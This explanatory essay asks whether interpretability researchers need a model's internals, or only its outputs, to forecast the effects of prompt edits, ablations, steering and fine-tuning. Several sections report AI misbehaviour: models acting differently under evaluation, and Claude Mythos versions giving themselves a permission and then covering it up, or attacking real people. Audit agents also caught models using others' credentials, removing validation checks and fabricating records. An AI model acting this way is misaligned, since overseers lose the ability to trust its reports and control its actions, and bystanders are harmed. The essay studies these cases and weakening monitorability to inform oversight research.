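# Predicting how a language model responds to interventions: are its outputs enough, or must its internals be known?

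## What does it mean to predict a model's response to an intervention?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of numbers (the weights) until it predicts the next word well. Nobody writes down the rules the trained model uses to answer a question, so researchers can't look them up. Interpretability research tries to explain why models produce the outputs they do. One way to test that work is to predict how a model will respond to an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the model or its input, and then make the change and check the result. Researchers disagree about what good predictions require. Some think one must know how the model works inside, while others think a record of its behaviour is enough.

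*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that illustrates the dispute. A user asks Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain an animation script. One function in the script, `randomNum(max, min)`, multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. So `randomNum(10, 2)` adds 2 to a whole number from 0 to 9, which gives a result from 2 to 11, but Gemma's explanation gives the range as 2 to 9.

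The names "max" and "min" are an obvious possible cause of the mistake. They suggest the two ends of a range, but in this code they are not. Renaming them `a` and `b`, which leaves the arithmetic unchanged, reduced the number of responses with the wrong range from 26 of 30 to 1 of 30. The dispute is about who could have predicted this result, and from what information.

### From text to probabilities

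A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then reads these vectors and adds its output to them (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026, *MicroLens*). Gemma-3-4B, a smaller relative of the model above, has 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again. The numbers computed along the way are called activations, and they change from prompt to prompt while the model's weights stay the same.

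Because of that random draw, the same prompt can give a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Gemma therefore makes the mistake at some rate, and a forecast usually predicts how much an intervention will change that rate. Thirty responses give only a rough estimate of it. If the true rate were one half, the number of mistakes would fall between 10 and 20 about 95% of the time.

### Prompt edits, internal edits and further training

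Renaming the parameters is a prompt edit, because it changes only the text. An internal edit changes the activations while the model runs. Researchers may ablate a component, which means removing its contribution, usually by replacing its output with zero or an average. Or they may steer the model by adding a chosen direction to the activations to push its behaviour one way. Zahedi and colleagues made an internal edit to Gemma-3-4B, which gives *Austin* a probability of 92% when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Without changing the prompt, they replaced the direction for *Texas* with the one for *California* in a single vector, at the token "Dallas" in layer 21, and the model then gave *Sacramento* a probability of 89%.

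Further training changes a model's weights. A developer might fine-tune Gemma on a few thousand correct explanations of code, and the effect would persist across every later prompt, including those unrelated to code.

The distinctions between these interventions depend partly on how we describe them. *Why Steering Works* (2026) describes both fine-tuning and activation edits as weight changes caused by a control signal. It reports that, across methods, stronger control brings out more of the target concept but makes the text less coherent and usable. Even under this shared description, some interventions have effects that are harder to predict than others. A person can read a prompt edit and reason about it. An activation edit can be a list of 2,560 numbers, which is much harder to interpret, and the weights that a training run will produce do not exist until the run is over.

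### What the predictor is allowed to see, and to do

People who test AI systems usually sort access into black-box and white-box. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) took these terms from software testing, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scheme. A black-box evaluator can query the model and examine its outputs. A white-box evaluator has full access to the model, including its activations and the ability to fine-tune it. A grey-box evaluator has a limited view of the internals.

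For forecasting, this sorting is too coarse at both ends. Someone who can send the model new prompts is far better placed than someone holding a fixed transcript, yet both count as black-box. And white-box access lumps together looking at activations and changing them. It helps to keep four situations apart:

- The predictor sees transcripts, meaning inputs and outputs, and nothing else.
- The predictor can also sample the model on prompts of its own choosing.
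- The predictor can read activations but alter nothing.
- The predictor can edit the internals, by ablation or steering for instance.

Some kinds of access make prediction pointless. A predictor that may sample the model can simply run the experiment, by renaming the parameters, drawing thirty responses and reporting the count. Karvonen and colleagues therefore held their predictors to read-only access. They barred edits to activations as well as to prompts, since either could come close to reproducing the result. The distinction between predicting and running the experiment is a bit blurry in practice, because a predictor that has tried the names `x` and `y` but not `a` and `b` is, strictly speaking, still forecasting, but only slightly.

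It is often better to run an experiment than to predict its result. Predictions are useful when the experiment is expensive or hard to undo, as with a long training run, or when there are too many experiments to run. For example, a model with 64 components of interest allows 64 single ablations and 2,016 ablations of pairs. Predictions also test explanations. "The parameter names misled the model" can sound convincing even if it is false, but it implies a prediction about what renaming the parameters will do, and that prediction can be wrong.

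### Having access is not the same as understanding

Suppose an engineer finds a direction in Gemma's activations and adds it at strengths 1, 2 and 3, and the error rate falls by 10, 20 and 30 percentage points. The engineer will predict a fall of 25 points at strength 2.5 and will probably be about right, without knowing why the direction works. The engineer has a response map, a fitted formula that gives the expected effect of each intervention in a stated set. A mechanistic explanation would describe which internal parts produce the errors and how they interact.

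Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, sets out methods for measuring such maps and warns that controlling a behaviour is not enough to identify the circuit behind it. A direction may steer a model well without representing the concept it appears to control.

Reading a model's internals without intervening on them can also mislead. Zahedi and colleagues used a "lens", a tool that decodes an activation vector into the words it most resembles, on questions like the one about Dallas. The name of the state or country was readable both at the city's token and at the position where the answer comes out. Swapping the name at the city's token could redirect the answer in 92–98% of cases, but the model was not using the name at the answer position. Someone with full access to the activations who saw *Texas* at the answer position and predicted that changing it would change the answer would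 have been wrong.

The field's vocabulary obscures this difference. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found that "mechanistic" in its narrow technical sense requires a claim about causal mechanisms inside the network, while in a broader sense it covers any research that describes a model's internals. So a result that "internals help" may mean that the numbers inside the model were useful as raw data, or that somebody understood them. Some understanding is also possible without access to internals. Researchers diagnosed the `randomNum` error from prompt edits alone, which identified a cause in the input but did not explain the computation.

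### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, from lowest to highest: association, intervention and counterfactual. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) gives examples of each. An association question is what a symptom indicates about a disease, an intervention question is whether taking aspirin will stop my headache, and a counterfactual question is whether my headache stopped because of the aspirin I took. Information from one level cannot answer questions at a higher one.

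All three arise for `randomNum`. Someone reading old transcripts might notice that wrong ranges are more common when the parameters are called "max" and "min", which is an association. The names may be the cause, or perhaps programmers who choose those names also write trickier functions. Renaming the parameters in one script and comparing the rates of wrong ranges answers the question about intervention. The counterfactual question is whether a particular response that already gave 2 to 9 would have given 2 to 11 under the other names.

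Pearl regards that last kind as out of reach of experiment alone, because nobody can rerun a drug trial on the same patients without the drug. Language models come closer to allowing it. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes a way to infer the random draws that could have produced an observed text and then to replay them under an intervention. Drawing thirty fresh responses does something else, since it measures the new rate and leaves the fate of any one answer open. (Much of the interpretability literature calls an edited prompt a "counterfactual" and then resamples. In Pearl's terms, these experiments are interventions.)

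In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the levels to models that refuse harmful requests. If some activations in a layer correlate with refusal, a researcher may conclude that refusal can be decoded from that layer. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may conclude that intervening there works under the tested conditions. Neither result establishes that those activations are *the* refusal mechanism, or that the edit will still work against a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals. Every forecast extends results from tested conditions to untested ones, so the choice of test cases matters a great deal.

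### Scoring a forecast

A held-out test uses cases that played no part in building the predictor. In one experiment, Erramilli used 72 of 128 combinations of component edits to fit a formula, 24 to choose between versions of it, and the remaining 32 only for the final score. This matters because rival explanations often fit the same data. Suppose every script used to build a predictor had parameters named `max` and `min`, in the unusual order with `max` first. Those scripts would fit equally well with the names misleading the model or the order misleading it. A held-out script with `min` first could distinguish the two explanations.

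A score also needs a baseline. If a predictor correctly predicts the effects of 76 out of 100 edits with an interpretability tool and 75 without it, the tool's uplift is one percentage point. Baselines can be high because many edits plainly do nothing and a capable predictor already has a lot of knowledge about code.

When the forecast is a number, two measures are common. Take four edits to the `randomNum` prompt, with invented figures for how many percentage points each takes off the error rate:

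| Edit | Actual fall | Forecast | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename to `a`, `b` | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Add a comment on the range | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Reverse the parameter order | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Rename to `upper`, `lower` | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Mean absolute error is the average size of the forecast errors, here 10 points. R-squared compares the forecasts with a baseline that always predicts the average effect, here 30. Under the formula in *The coefficient of determination R-squared is more informative than SMAPE, MAE, MAPE* (Chicco, Warrens and Jurman, 2021), it equals 1 minus the ratio of the forecasts' summed squared errors (400) to the baseline's (3,800), which gives about 0.89. A perfect forecast scores 1, the baseline scores 0, and anything worse than the baseline scores below 0. The two measures can diverge sharply. If the actual falls had been 35, 30, 30 and 25, forecasts that each missed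 by 10 points would still have a mean absolute error of 10, but an R-squared of −7.

Often the forecast is instead the probability that an edit will change the behaviour at all. These forecasts are usually scored by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is also used to compare diagnostic tests in medicine. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* defines it as the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two edits that change the behaviour were given probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, and two that don't were given 0.6 and 0.2. Three of the four possible pairings are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5. Only the order counts, so halving all four probabilities would not change the score. Even a perfect ranking can lead to poor decisions. Erramilli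 (2026), in *ObserverBench*, reports a monitor with an AUROC of 1.000 that allocated a fixed budget of interventions poorly because it ignored how much harm each case would do.

### Explanations as aids to prediction

Counterfactual simulatability is the idea of judging an explanation by the predictions it supports. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied it to the explanations that models write for their own answers. If a model says eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The explanation is good if the model's answers match such expectations.

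The contrast they draw with faithfulness, meaning consistency with the model's own decision process, matters to the debate over internals. A complete printout of a model's weights is perfectly faithful, since one could run it and get every answer right, but a human reader could predict almost nothing from it.

Chen and colleagues measured precision, the share of related questions on which the answer a reader inferred from the model's explanation matched the model's actual answer. They counted only questions for which the explanation implied an answer. They also measured generality, the variety of those questions. On yes-or-no questions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then leading models, reached a precision of about 80%, while random guessing would give 50%. In one example, GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because pork is not commonly eaten in Morocco, but then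 answered that pork belly would not be hard to find there. How plausible people found an explanation did not correlate with its precision.

That 80% has no baseline, so we can't tell how much the explanations added. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) provides one. GPT-5-mini was given a model's answer to one question about a Wikipedia passage and had to predict the model's answer to another, first without an explanation and then with one, over 1,204 pairs of questions. For Llama-3-8B, reasoning the model wrote before answering raised exact matches by 24.0 percentage points. An explanation written after the answer added 3.2 points, and a list of the most influential words added nothing.

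When the predictor used Llama's reasoning to forecast other models' answers, the average gain was still 18.2 points. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore carried over to models that had not written the reasoning, which suggests that the reasoning mostly helped the predictor with the passage and gave it little information about Llama.

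## Why do some researchers think internals are needed, and others that outputs suffice?

Two systems can give the same answers for different reasons, so they may respond differently when the questions change. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, illustrate this with theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. Michal Kosinski gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, stories of the kind psychologists use to test whether children understand false beliefs, and it did about as well as a nine-year-old. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to such stories, which still involved a false belief, and models did much worse. A child who passes the original test is probably keeping track of what the character knows, while a model might pass because it was trained on many similar stories. Millière and Buckner conclude that inputs and outputs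 don't provide enough evidence about the process between them, and that serious research on what models can do has to study that process.

Ullman's result is a good reason to distrust a handful of familiar test questions. But he exposed the problem just by editing prompts to make the questions less familiar, and he didn't look inside a model either.

### What a mechanism adds

Millière and Buckner also argue that someone who knows the parts of a mechanism and how they interact has more ways to change what it does than someone who can only describe its behaviour. For example, a language model tends to continue the text "ABABA" with "B". Saying that the model continues repeated patterns only restates this observation. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the mechanism that researchers found, in which components called induction heads search for an earlier "A" and, together with other components, retrieve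 the token that followed it. Anyone who knows this mechanism can identify which components to ablate if the copying is unwanted. Even this well-studied account is incomplete, because it doesn't explain how the model recognises a repeating pattern.

The obvious reply is that people often control things they don't understand. An engineer, for example, can measure the effect of a steering direction at three strengths and then pick a fourth. Millière and Buckner agree that a complete mathematical description of a model, such as a printout of its weights, explains little on its own. They want an account of the model's parts and their roles, but for large models researchers have mostly obtained only fragments of one.

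Casper and colleagues argue that auditors should get more access to models because an auditor who has a model's weights can attack it more effectively. The auditor can calculate how each small change to an input would shift the output, which makes finding a harmful prompt much faster than trial and error. The auditor can also fine-tune the model to bring out abilities that ordinary prompting leaves hidden. Both techniques require the weights but very little understanding of them. They are better ways to run experiments, so one can accept this argument and still doubt that internals are needed to forecast the effect of a prompt edit.

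Behavioural audits can also reveal a lot about a model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, describes AI agents that change a model's tasks and surroundings, watch how it responds and adapt their next attempt. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks and fabricating records. Such a search can show that a failure exists but not that no others remain, and the same is true of a search that uses the weights.

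Auditors can also use information beyond a model's outputs and activations. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. The interpretability company Goodfire will analyse internals. Apollo Research gets access to the models, their training data and records of changes made during training, and can talk to staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Still, the arrangement suggests that auditors should not consider only outputs and internals, because they may learn more about a model's likely behaviour from what its developers trained it on.

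### Models that suspect a test

Records of a model's behaviour often come from tests. If the model recognises tests and acts differently in them, those records may be a poor guide to how it will behave in deployment. This is probably the most pressing objection to relying on outputs.

Anthropic looked for such recognition in the internals of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored whether the model treated the situation as a test and whether this affected a choice it made. The judge found both in 43% of transcripts, against 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. A model that suspects a test might behave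 better or worse than it otherwise would.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in comparable real sessions of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six respected them less often in the test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the gaps as 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being under evaluation in 57.0–83.7% of test cases and 4.6–23.5% of real ones.

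The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of the gap. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material. Differences between the cases could also explain those figures, so Hsu and Arnesen edited the prompts as well. Telling the agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but stating the right or the wrong objective changed the success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

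These results give some support to both sides. Using the test scores to predict performance in real use would have produced errors of up to 37 points. But as OpenAI notes, the models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in production, so the scores still helped to compare models. The tests matched real sessions only approximately, and six models is a small sample. Hsu and Arnesen also found the likely reason for the gap without examining any model's internals, by reading what the models wrote and changing their inputs.

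That approach depends on models writing down what they think, and this is becoming less dependable. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models better at predicting text can also reason better without writing anything down, and that reinforcement learning can give models more control over what they write. They call these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect monitoring to get harder as models grow. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening,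 some faster than the researchers expected.

Internals can sometimes reveal what a model's outputs leave out. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes an early version of Mythos Preview that inserted code to give itself a permission it lacked, then removed the code and described the removal as innocent tidying. For the same step, a tool that translates activations into words produced the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection". Anthropic called such cover-ups extremely rare, and the released version seems to behave better.

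Detecting misbehaviour is a different task from predicting it. If a model's actions follow a stable pattern, researchers can predict later actions from earlier ones without knowing the model's reasons. The reasons matter when the pattern depends on something that isn't in the transcript, such as how the model interprets the purpose of a test.

When a model suspects it is being tested, that also casts more doubt on its good behaviour than on its bad behaviour. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real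 people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model dismisses the setting as a simulation in its reasoning.

### The case for studying behaviour

In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Ari Holtzman and Chenhao Tan argue for studying models through their outputs. They compare a language model to a new kind of organism, trained rather than programmed, and prompting to the behavioural science of that organism. Researchers discovered much of what models can do by prompting them, including that models can learn a new task from a few worked examples in the prompt. Holtzman and Tan think prompting deserves the same standing as work on internals, but they don't say it makes that work unnecessary. Few people seem to argue that outputs always suffice. The more common view is that experiments on behaviour are often the better use of a researcher's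 time.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) largely agree in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, although they support mechanistic research. They call the split between behavioural and mechanistic methods misleading at best. Researchers have to describe a behaviour carefully before they can look for its mechanism, and the way a model fails on unusual cases can rule out some possible mechanisms. They complain that mechanistic researchers use too little of this evidence.

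Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott criticize mechanistic interpretability more strongly in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that meteorologists don't forecast storms by tracking every molecule, and that a terabyte-sized model may not compress into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They add that years of research have produced little. But they reject only the search for small mechanisms. They propose studying and steering broad patterns of activity across many neurons, which requires access to activations, so their argument gives little support to using transcripts alone.

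Mechanists can answer the argument from complexity by noting that a short description can be a mechanistic explanation and support forecasts. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a toy network with thirteen variables, four of them inputs. A much simpler description, with seven variables, is that the network checks whether the first two inputs match, whether the last two match, and then whether those two answers agree. This description also correctly predicts the effects of certain internal edits. For example, forcing its answer about the first pair to be "match" gives the same result as setting the corresponding pair of units in the network to equal values. This toy case leaves open whether descriptions this compact exist for large language models.

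Nick Cammarata of Goodfire is optimistic that a model's internals can be understood. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimated that roughly 90% of the units had one main function and that only 2–4% remained unexplained. He thinks that explaining one neuron narrows down the possible explanations of its neighbours, so understanding a whole network may prove easier than understanding only the parts that matter for safety. Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), considers the work important but the excitement around it overdone. Labels for neurons are also not yet enough to predict the effects of an intervention, because knowing that a neuron responds to bargains doesn't tell researchers how the model's answers will change if that neuron is removed.

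### Judging methods by what they can do

A third group prefers to settle the question by experiment. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards solving problems directly. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda proposed grounding the work in proxy tasks, which researchers can test on today's models and which stand in for a larger safety problem. On this view, researchers can measure how much a tool helps without first deciding whether internals are necessary.

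Disappointing results contributed a lot to this change. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how researchers in 2023 began to map "features", combinations of neurons that seemed to stand for concepts. Different teams then produced different maps of the same model, and for practical work such as lie detection, simpler methods generally did as well as the maps or better.

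Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. Its interpretability team once aimed mainly to understand fully how models work. According to Lindsey, it now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. But one of his reasons is that outputs and written reasoning may soon reveal less, which makes tools that inspect activations more urgent.

The weak point of the pragmatic approach is the choice of task, because a method may do well on a proxy and fail at what the proxy stands for. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list this among the field's open problems in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They believe that behavioural safety measures are not robust to sophisticated failures, such as a model deceiving its developers, but admit that it isn't clear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough to replace behavioural ones where those fail.

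### Can a relation explain anything without a mechanism?

The best theoretical support for working from behaviour comes from the philosopher James Woodward. His *Making Things Happen* (2003) defines causation in terms of intervention. Roughly, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X, with everything else held fixed, would change Y or its probability. Explaining Y means identifying what makes a difference to it and saying what would have happened if things had been different. None of this requires knowing what lies between X and Y. Doctors gave patients aspirin, and could predict that it would relieve their pain, for some seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 that it works by blocking the body's production of substances called prostaglandins.

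By this standard, the parameter names explain the mistake about `randomNum`, even though nobody traced the computation. Woodward requires more than one successful experiment, because the relation has to remain stable across some range of interventions and background conditions. A relation that holds across a wider range explains more.

Mechanists accept most of this. Millière and Buckner cite Woodward in support of their own view, as do Williams and colleagues, because he gives them a test for whether an internal part matters, which is to change it and see what happens. They also ask how one could know in advance the range of cases in which a relation will hold. Seeing it hold in every case so far doesn't reveal where it will fail, but knowing the mechanism can help predict some of the failures. For example, Vane's discovery that aspirin blocks the production of prostaglandins also explained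 why it irritates the stomach, because prostaglandins protect the stomach lining. Later work on the same mechanism led drug companies to painkillers that were gentler on the stomach.

One of those drugs was Vioxx, which Merck withdrew in 2004 after a trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Researchers had used the mechanism to identify a useful new intervention, but they still needed trials to learn its other effects.

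### Two lessons from economics

Economists had a version of this argument about government policy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unemployment equals 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation), all in per cent. For years people expect inflation of 2%. An economist who looks only at inflation and unemployment finds that unemployment equals 6 − 0.5 × inflation, and this formula fits every year on record. The government then raises inflation to 6% because the formula predicts unemployment of 3%. Once people come to expect 6% inflation, unemployment returns to 5%.

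Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976) that people base their decisions partly on the policy they live under, so a change of policy can break the regularities that economists observed under the old one. He wanted forecasters to model how people make those decisions, which he hoped would stay the same when the policy changed. The gap that Hsu and Arnesen found is similar, because the models' behaviour depended on what they took their situation to be, and this differed between testing and real use. The parallel is weaker for an ordinary prompt edit, because the model's weights stay fixed and it doesn't learn from one run to the next. Further training is closer to the problem Lucas described, since it changes the weights that produced the recorded outputs.

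Jacob Marschak argued in 1953 that a forecaster may need to know very little of the structure. The economist James Heckman later gave the name Marschak's maxim to the idea that a forecast needs only those parts of the structure that the planned policy affects. Marschak's example was a monopolist who pays a tax on each unit sold. Suppose the firm knows from experience that, with a tax of 1 per unit, it earns a profit of 500 if it sells 100 units and 510 if it sells 120. If the tax rises to 2, those profits become 400 and 390, so the firm should cut its sales to 100. It can work this out without knowing its customers' demand curve or even its own costs. If a rival is about to enter the market, the old figures are no longer enough, because demand for the firm's product will change.

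Applied to language models, the maxim implies that whether internals are needed depends on the planned intervention. To predict the effect of renaming parameters in more scripts of the same kind, researchers need to know how the error rate depends on the names, and the model's behaviour can show this. To predict the effect of an ablation, they need to know what the component contributes, though measurements of earlier ablations may be enough. To predict the effect of further training, they need to know how the training will change the model, which they can't determine from a transcript or a diagram of its current circuits.

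The maxim assumes that the forecaster knows what the intervention changes. A tax law specifies this, but a steering direction comes with no such description. An engineer who adds one to correct the model's explanations of code may also change how it writes code or answers unrelated questions.

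## Can two models give the same outputs and still respond differently to the same intervention?

They can, and two networks small enough to work through by hand show how. Each takes a number x and copies it into two hidden units, u and v. Network A outputs 0.5u + 0.5v, while network B outputs 1u + 0v. Because u and v both equal x, both networks return x for every input, and nobody could tell them apart by feeding in numbers and reading the results. They come apart when someone changes their insides:

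| Intervention | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|
| Change the input from 4 to 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Set u to zero, with x = 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Set v to zero, with x = 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Add 1 to u, with x = 4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Take one training step, with x = 1 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

Changing the input corresponds to a prompt edit, setting a unit to zero is an ablation, and adding 1 to a unit is steering. Network B does not use v, so ablating v leaves its output unchanged, while ablating u removes the output entirely. Network A depends equally on both units.

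For the training step, suppose the developer wants an output of 0 for the input 1, measures the error as half the squared difference, and uses a step size of 0.1. The step lowers each weight by 0.1 times the rate at which the error rises with that weight. Both networks start with an output of 1. The weights on u and v in the output formula each fall by 0.1, to 0.4 and 0.4 in A and to 0.9 and −0.1 in B. The weights that copy x into u and v start at 1, and each falls by 0.1 times the initial output weight on its unit, to 0.95 and 0.95 in A and to 0.9 and 1 in B. The new output is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.76 in A and 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.71 in B.

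Knowing a language model's outputs completely would mean knowing the probability of each possible next token after every possible text. This would be enough to predict the effect of any prompt edit, since an edited prompt is just another text, but not necessarily the effects of internal edits or further training.

Reading activations wouldn't distinguish A from B either, because u and v have the same values in both networks on any input. A predictor would need the weights or the result of at least one internal edit.

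### How much freedom equal outputs leave

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out the general case for networks of this type, which have two layers and only multiply and add. The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix W₁ and the second multiplies the result by W₂, so the weights affect the output only through their product, W₂W₁. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix, leaves every output the same because the two changes cancel. For example, a Q with rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) turns A into B. To show how much freedom this leaves, Braun and colleagues chose weights for a network that places items correctly in a hierarchy while its hidden activity, when plotted, forms the shape of an elephant.

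*PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space* (Honavar, Keshri and colleagues, 2026) uses "fiber" for the set of all weight settings that produce the same behaviour. Any score that depends only on a model's predictions is the same throughout a fiber, so a benchmark that uses such a score can't show which of those settings a developer's model has.

Training may still favour some models over others with the same outputs. Braun and colleagues show that if a network has the smallest possible weights for its task, the data determine its hidden representations up to rotation and reflection. Robustness to random noise in the weights also narrows the possibilities, but robustness to noise in the inputs and good performance on new data do not. A model that generalises well could therefore still have almost any hidden representation.

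Two networks with the same outputs can respond differently to an ablation even if both have the smallest possible weights. Let network C have all four weights equal to √0.5, and let network D have weights of 1 on the path through u and 0 on the other path. Both return x, and both have the smallest total of squared weights that can do so. Setting u to zero halves C's output and reduces D's to zero. Yet the training step described above takes both from 1 to exactly 0.81. So networks that respond identically to one kind of intervention, such as training, can still respond differently to another, such as ablation.

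### What a finite number of tests can establish

All of this assumed a predictor who knows every output, but nobody has a complete record of a language model's outputs. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ ten-token prompts, so a real predictor has to extrapolate from a tiny sample, even when predicting the effect of a prompt edit.

Edward Moore studied this problem in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). His machines have a finite number of internal states, and each input moves the machine from one state to another. An experimenter can choose the inputs and watch the outputs but can't see the states. Moore proved that, for any machine and any finite set of tests, some other machine would give the same results on those tests but a different result on a further one.

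Suppose a box has a button and a lamp, and the lamp has stayed off for 1,000 presses. The lamp may never light, or the box may count presses and light it on the 1,001st. Another 1,000 presses would rule out that second possibility, but not a box that lights the lamp on the 2,001st press.

A limit on the machine's size changes the answer. If the box has at most 1,000 states and the lamp has not lit after 1,000 presses, it never will, because the box must have returned to an earlier state and can only repeat itself from there. But such a limit can be too weak to be useful if the box has more than one button. A lock that opens on a single ten-digit code needs only eleven states to track progress through the code, yet finding the code could take up to ten billion tries. Similarly, if developers had trained a language model to misbehave on one secret phrase, knowing the model's size would be little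 help in finding the phrase.

*Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) shows that a learner can identify a machine's behaviour exactly by using two kinds of query. In a membership query, the learner asks whether the machine accepts a particular string. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete hypothesis about the machine and asks whether it is correct. If it isn't, the learner receives a counterexample, a string on which the hypothesis fails. For the lock, a single counterexample reveals the code. In general, the work grows only moderately with the number of states and the length of the counterexamples.

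Prompting a language model is much like making a membership query, but nobody can answer an equivalence query about one, so random testing is the usual substitute. A hypothesis that is wrong on at least 1% of inputs has less than a 5% chance of passing 300 randomly chosen tests. Held-out tests are therefore trustworthy for inputs drawn in the same way as the test cases, but they don't protect against the secret phrase.

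Even when Angluin's learner succeeds, it finds the smallest machine that gives the right outputs, and the actual box may work differently inside. Inferring the full behaviour from a sample of outputs is therefore a separate problem from inferring the internals from the full behaviour.

### When outputs reveal the weights

A predictor can learn far more from outputs if it knows the network's architecture and sees precise numbers instead of yes-or-no answers. Much of the research on this concerns ReLU networks. A ReLU unit passes on positive inputs and gives zero otherwise, so the network's output consists of straight pieces, with a kink wherever a unit switches on or off.

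Querying the network y = max(0, x − 2) would show a flat line up to x = 2 and a slope of 1 beyond it. The position of the kink gives the ratio of the unit's constant term to its incoming weight, and the change in slope gives the product of its incoming and outgoing weights. But y = 0.5 × max(0, 2x − 4) has the same kink and slope, so no query can distinguish the two networks. Rescaling a unit this way never changes a ReLU network's outputs, and neither does reordering the units in a layer.

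Rolnick and Kording (2019) showed in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* that if these are the only ambiguities, one can often reconstruct everything else, both in theory and in practice. With several inputs, the kinks form surfaces. A first-layer unit's surface is flat, while a deeper unit's surface bends where it crosses those of earlier units, which helps identify each unit's layer. According to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026), work from the early 1990s established that the outputs of a network with smooth units such as tanh determine its weights, except for the order of the units and certain changes of sign.

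Rolnick and Kording also found that some ReLU networks have further ambiguities. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) proved that every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has a region of weight settings where the outputs determine the weights, up to rescaling and reordering. They also constructed regions where the outputs leave further ambiguities, even though no smaller version of the network could compute the same function. The theorem covers nearly all architectures, but it doesn't establish what share of weight settings are recoverable, or whether training tends to reach them.

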